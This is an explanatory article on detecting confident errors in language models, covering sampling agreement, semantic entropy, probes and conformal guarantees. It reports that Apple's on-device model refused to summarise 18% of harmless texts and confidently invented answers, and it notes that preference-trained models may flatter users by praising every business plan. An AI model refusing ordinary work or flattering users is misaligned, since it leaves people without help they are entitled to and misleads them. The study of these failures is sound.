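Apple lets developers build its small language model into their apps. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the device, usually with no larger model or human reviewer to catch its mistakes. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the version available to developers in an August 2026 study. Apple's published results cover a more specialised version that outside developers can't use.

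The auditors asked Apple's model 110 questions with false premises, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model correctly declined or pointed out the mistake 31% of the time. The other 69% of the time, it invented an answer and stated its confidence as at least 80 out of 100. Three small models from Google, Meta and Mistral did this 7% to 26% of the time. Apple's model also refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, and its more permissive setting made no difference. The other models refused none of these texts.

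On ordinary factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%. It was equally high for right and wrong answers (AUROC 0.47), and 68% of the answers were both confident and wrong. The grader required a match with a recorded answer, so it may have marked some correct answers as wrong.

Pandey and colleagues then tested whether a reader could spot the errors from their appearance. They took 3,019 confident short answers, of which 2,161 were wrong, and measured 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedging words, specific details and stated confidence. A classifier trained on all 15 had an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Apple's model is not unusual in this, since the AUROC for Google's Gemma was 0.54, although the paper describes the errors of Apple's model as harder to detect than any other model's. A reader who knows the subject may still notice a wrong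 answer, since the features cover only how it looks.

In one check that did work, the software asks the same question five times, with some randomness in word choice, and replies only if the answers agree well enough.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Confident inventions, 76 false-premise questions | 75.0% | 2.6% |
| Confident wrong answers, 103 factual questions | 57.3% | 4.9% |
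| Coverage, factual questions | 100% | 28.2% |
| Selective accuracy, factual questions | 42.7% | 82.8% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because every question in that set calls for a refusal and a program that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. The factual questions are a better test. The percentages there correspond to 44 right and 59 wrong answers without the check, and 24 right and 5 wrong with it, so the check removed 54 wrong answers and 20 right ones. If a right answer earns one point, the check is worthwhile whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.37 points. It also requires five times as much computation, which drains a phone's battery and slows its replies, although the phone can generate the five answers in parallel.

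### The model's own confidence

The check that takes the least computation uses a number the model already provides and withholds the answer if that number is too low. This assumes that wrong answers get lower numbers than right ones. Pandey and colleagues compared several such signals on trivia and mathematics problems. These are the AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | Trivia | Mathematics |
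|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging in the reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Larger models' stated confidence is more informative, but its accuracy varies with the task. In the document audit, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82% of the time when it stated 98% confidence. On a chart-reading quiz in the same paper, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, it averaged 98% confidence and was right 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% on that quiz but was right 84% of the time. A user who saw "98%" could not have known which of these cases applied.

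Calibration on some tasks has improved quickly. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on this task. Most models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-calibrated model in *ConfidenceBench*, was instead consistently underconfident, so a confidence threshold would reject some of its correct answers. Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking, as Khaitan and colleagues found with open conjectures.

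If the developer makes token probabilities available, software can read those instead of asking the model for a number, but they can also be misleading. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. The first picks one of several possible names and has a probability of 0.4, and the other nine complete the sentence, at 0.99 each. The geometric mean is 0.90, so a program that uses this average will treat a 40% guess as 90% certain.

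### Distance from the training data

*Out-of-distribution detection* asks whether an input resembles the training data. A typical method uses a classifier's internal features, which are the numbers in its second-to-last layer. It compares a new input's features with the average for each class in training:

distance to class c = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

Here x is the list of features, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary. If the features vary independently, dividing by the normal variation makes a deviation of 6 count as 9 for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but only 0.36 for one with a standard deviation of 10. The software flags the input as unfamiliar if even the nearest class is too far away.

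The distance method assumes that an unfamiliar input produces different features from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the distance method scored an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Using low confidence as the warning sign has a similar problem. The network can classify a blurred cat with low confidence, even though it was trained on cats, and can classify a dog as a cat with high confidence.

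Larger networks trained on a thousand classes had the same problem. Li and colleagues gave a simple classifier labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, which a real detector would not have. The classifier still could not separate the hardest cases cleanly. A better distance formula can't fix this if the network hasn't learned to represent the difference.

Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign that a model will get an input wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as when software routes a customer's message to the right department. Distance from familiar data distinguished the models' errors from their correct answers little or no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. Some distant inputs were easy, and some familiar-looking knowledge questions were hard. Tests of the COVID-19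 classifiers on data from new hospitals were more informative because the data included diagnoses as well as unfamiliar images.

Distance is much better at detecting changes in a whole stream of inputs. When the stream switched to a new subject, a distance monitor detected the change in 97% to 98% of trials, after about 12 inputs on average. But when only the frequency of each correct answer changed, it detected the change in at most 1% of trials, because every input still looked normal. Comparing the mix of answers with the usual mix detected 95% to 99% of those changes, after about 36 inputs.

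### Agreement across repeated answers

Sampling checks look for disagreement when a model answers the same question several times. The best-known version is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed to ignore differences in wording:

1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in word choice.
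2. Another model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers share a group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same.
3. The software calculates how evenly the answers are spread across the groups.

If p is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All 10 the same | 0 |
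| 9 and 1 | 0.33 nats |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 nats |
| All 10 different | 2.30 nats |

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The software abstains when the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated over the exact wording scored 0.691, because it also rises when a model words the same answer differently. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

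The method works because a guess tends to change when the model is asked the same question again. When Farquhar and colleagues asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, the model sometimes gave the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Either answer looks authoritative on its own. In the ten-token example, the name with a probability of 0.4 would appear in all five of five samples only about 1% of the time, so sampling would usually reveal a guess that the average token probability had hidden.

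The result depends on how the samples are drawn. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a very small model that chose option D on a multiple-choice question with almost no uncertainty about the token, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Under the same settings, nearly every sample should have been D, so these were presumably drawn with more randomness. More randomness can reveal alternative answers, but too much will make a model's answers vary even on questions it can answer correctly.

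Grouping by meaning is another source of error. Farquhar and colleagues' method once treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date. Grouping can also combine answers that should be separate. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) grouped answers on seven tests by text similarity. On the questions where a model hallucinated, all its answers fell into one group between 39% and 99% of the time, which made the entropy zero.

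With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62. On one set of financial texts, it scored 0.49, while a version that used degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.75, so the answers must have varied in a way that the grouping did not capture. Two summaries that differ only in one figure are very similar as texts, but that figure may be all that matters. A score based on token probabilities did better than standard semantic entropy on all seven tests with this model, at 0.56 to 0.81, though no method was best in every case.

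### Errors the model repeats

Sampling worked well in the audit of Apple's model, but in Huang and colleagues' September 2026 study of tuned chat models it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51. The two studies covered different errors. Apple's model gave nearly every answer a high stated confidence, so the audit's "confident errors" included many guesses that changed between samples. The September study included only errors whose average token probability was at least 0.95.

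A three-token answer with that average has a probability of at least 0.95³, or 86%, of being generated in full. Selecting errors by this standard is therefore nearly the same as selecting errors that the model will repeat. The sampling settings made repetition even more likely. At each step, Huang and colleagues allowed only the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. A token with a probability of 95% reaches that 90% alone, so the model could not have chosen any other. Sampling with fewer restrictions might have exposed more of the errors, though probably not most of them.

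Darshan, A and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately in *The Detectability Gap* (2026). They asked four models each factual question three times, then split the questions a model got wrong every time into those where most of its answers agreed and those where they didn't. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the correct answer is football. The table gives results for one set of trivia questions. The last column, calculated from the others, is the AUROC for all errors together.

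| Model | Share of errors repeated | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Dream 7B | 30% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The same check looks much better on Dream than on LLaDA, mainly because Dream repeats fewer of its errors. Across all models and datasets, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for varying errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated ones. Where the AUROC fell below 0.5, the check tended to rate repeated errors as more trustworthy than correct answers.

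Darshan and colleagues point out that part of this gap is circular, because they used agreement both to divide the errors and to detect them. They therefore tried two other measures of how much the full responses varied. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. These measures also compare repeated answers, so they are not completely independent of the original division.

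A model repeats an error when it gives most of its probability to the wrong answer. It may have learned a common misconception, or strongly associated the question with the wrong name. Asking again samples from the same probabilities, so it cannot reveal that they favour a wrong answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distracting context and unstable reasoning, and finds that no type of detector is best on every test.

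Asking a second model can help detect confident errors. LLaDA and Dream got the same 347 questions wrong. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. The variation in Dream's answers would therefore have been a useful warning about many of LLaDA's errors. On another 67, both models repeated an error. If they repeated the same one, comparing them would only have made it look more credible.

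### Probes of internal activity

Developers can use probes to look for errors as well as mirages. They collect answers labelled right or wrong, record the model's internal values for each, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. The trained probe needs only one pass through the model, so it uses far less compute than sampling.

Simple probes do very well on standard tests. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) covers 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that internal values differ between hallucinated and other outputs mainly in their averages, so a probe can be little more than a weighted sum of those values. AUROCs are about 0.90 to 0.96 for the three model families it reports in detail. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, where sampling checks did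 no better than chance, and 0.90 to 0.93 on a harder test.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the probes would work in use. Both papers report results from the layer where the probe worked best, but a developer would have to choose a layer without seeing the test results. HaluEval also pairs each question with a correct answer and one that ChatGPT wrote to be false, so a probe may partly be detecting the style of the false answers. A sampling check that uses only the question would give both answers the same score, which may be why sampling did so badly.

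A probe is also a trained system, so it can do worse on data unlike its training data. A detector in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), trained on one model's internal values, had an AUROC of only 0.33 to 0.59 on other models. The paper's stronger detector scored from 0.59 to 0.91 on datasets left out of its training. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on internal values got worse on unfamiliar data, where people most need a warning.

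A probe can work without access to the model that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a second, open model reads the answer, and the probe examines that model's internal values. Leaving one answer-writing model out of the probe's training lowered its AUROC by only about 0.02. But each probe works with only one reading model, layer and numerical precision, so changing the reading model means training a new probe.

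Internal activity can help detect repeated errors, at least in some models. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models, which fill in an answer gradually instead of writing it from left to right. Darshan and colleagues trained a detector on when each model settled on its words and how its confidence changed. For repeated errors, the detector had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, which is better than agreement but well short of reliable. Huang and colleagues were less successful with an untrained method that reads a model's provisional answer at each layer, because these answers changed across layers in nearly the same way for confident errors as for confident correct answers.

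### Which question did the model answer?

Some confident errors are reasonable answers to a different question. Suppose a user asks when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize. She won only two, but a model might reason about her second, the 1911 prize in chemistry, and reply "1911".

In *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) detect such errors with a method called Trace Inversion. The model first writes out its reasoning. Then, given only that reasoning, it reconstructs the question that the reasoning most likely answers. Three tools compare this question with the original: a measure of text similarity, a language model, and a detector that checks whether one text supports another. If most of them find a mismatch, the system abstains. In the Curie example, "second" in place of "third" should be enough to count as a mismatch, although the measure of text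 similarity could easily miss it.

The researchers tested four models on nine datasets and counted a decision as correct if the system answered a question it would get right or declined one it would get wrong. Trace Inversion beat the five alternatives in 33 of the 36 model-dataset pairs, by an average of 8.7% over the best of them. Overall, it made the correct decision 70% to 76% of the time, depending on the model. None of the alternatives compared repeated answers to the same question, so the results don't show whether Trace Inversion is better than semantic entropy.

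The method assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model interpreted the question, which isn't always true. It is also poorly suited to factual errors. If a model reasons about which sport Masahito Noto plays and wrongly answers baseball, it has still interpreted the question correctly, so a faithful reconstruction of the question would match the original and would not reveal the error.

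### From a score to a guarantee

All of these checks produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which the system abstains. Abstaining based on a score is called *selective prediction*. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a predictor combined with a selector that determines whether to answer. A stricter threshold lowers coverage (the share of questions answered) and, if the score tracks correctness, raises selective accuracy (accuracy on those questions).

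The classic way to set the threshold is a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. It works like the correctness threshold for factual questions. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs d, the system should answer only when its probability p of being right satisfies

p > 1 − d

The rule is optimal if p is the true probability. The stated confidence of Apple's model is almost always near 99%, so the model would hardly ever abstain if the rule used that confidence as p.

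*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from data instead of trusting the model's probabilities. The developer sets aside m labelled examples and gives each a score for how badly the model's prediction fits the correct answer, such as one minus the probability it assigned to that answer. For an allowed error rate α, *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) gives the threshold as the score in this position, counting from the lowest:

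k = (m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. For a new question, the system keeps every answer with a score no higher than that. This set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, though a bad model will produce large sets. The proof requires the new question and the examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as when they all come at random from the same source. Changing the model or its settings after calibration can break this condition.

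A system can answer when its set contains one option and abstain otherwise, but the 90% guarantee covers all questions together, so it does little to limit the error rate among those the system answers. Guarantees on the chance that a system both answers and is wrong have a similar problem. If it answers ten questions out of 100 and gets five wrong, that chance is 5%, but half of its answers are false. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore aims to limit the error rate among answered questions, which is the rate that matters to a user.

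Saeed and colleagues certify that rate directly, with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. It tries thresholds from strict to lenient on labelled examples. For each, it calculates a 90% confidence upper limit on the error rate, and stops at the first threshold whose limit is above the target. This takes a lot of data. To certify an error rate below 5%, a threshold must let through at least 45 examples with no errors, or 77 with one error.

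### Guarantees after a shift

In October 2026, Saeed and colleagues took thresholds certified on familiar data and tested them on nine kinds of changed input, including new subjects, reworded options and requests that fitted none of the options. They trained each model three times, for 27 tests in all.

| Target error rate | Model size (parameters) | Changed inputs answered | Error rate among answers | Tests above target |
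|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 billion | 0.0% | no answers | 0 of 27 |
| 5% | 4 billion | 1.4% | not given | 0 of 27 |
| 10% | 0.6 billion | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| 10% | 4 billion | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

At the 5% target, the system answered so few inputs that it never exceeded the target. In five of the six runs it answered none of the familiar inputs either, usually because there were too few calibration examples to certify any threshold, so the changes to the inputs were not the main reason. Adding examples from two other kinds of changed input let a similar system answer 20% and 50% of the test inputs, but it exceeded the 5% target in 4 and 7 of the 27 tests.

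At the 10% target, the system's average error rate was well within the limit, but its error rate exceeded 10% in some tests. No guarantee covered these cases, because the changed inputs did not come from the same source as the calibration data. A simpler conformal method, which answered when only one option remained, answered more of the changed inputs (54% and 74%) but got 24.5% and 12.1% of those answers wrong.

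After some changes, no confidence threshold worked well. When the smaller model classified banking queries into 77 categories or financial news into 20, even the most confident 5% of its decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. In another test, the researchers removed the correct option, so every remaining answer was wrong. The system abstained on only about 40% of these questions.

If a guarantee limits only errors, a system can easily meet it by abstaining. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore require certificates to guarantee a minimum coverage as well, and require an explicit refusal when no such guarantee is possible. Their procedure certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when given the exact shift in the inputs, but only eight when it had to estimate the shift from data. None of those certificates was violated. On a real shift, from questions about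 Wikipedia passages to questions about news stories, it refused to certify anything, which is disappointing for a company that wants to automate the work but more useful than a guarantee that fails.

### When the objective is wrong

The hospital algorithm that predicted cost could have passed any of these checks. It was well calibrated for cost, and the patients it scored could closely resemble those in its training data. Running it again on the same patient would have returned the same score. A probe trained to recognise bad cost predictions would not be expected to flag an accurate one, even when a sicker patient lost a place because of it.

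A statistical guarantee would not have helped either, because it defines errors by the labels. If those labels are costs, a certified error rate of 5% covers only errors in predicting costs. Chat models have the same problem. If preference training has taught a model to praise every business plan, ten samples will contain the same praise in different words, and their semantic entropy will be zero. Reconstructing the question won't reveal anything, since the model did answer the question.

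A hospital could calibrate its threshold on counts of chronic illness instead of costs, and certification might then fail, as it should. But a hospital with those counts can compare them directly with the scores, as the label audit did, and learn which patients the algorithm scores too low.
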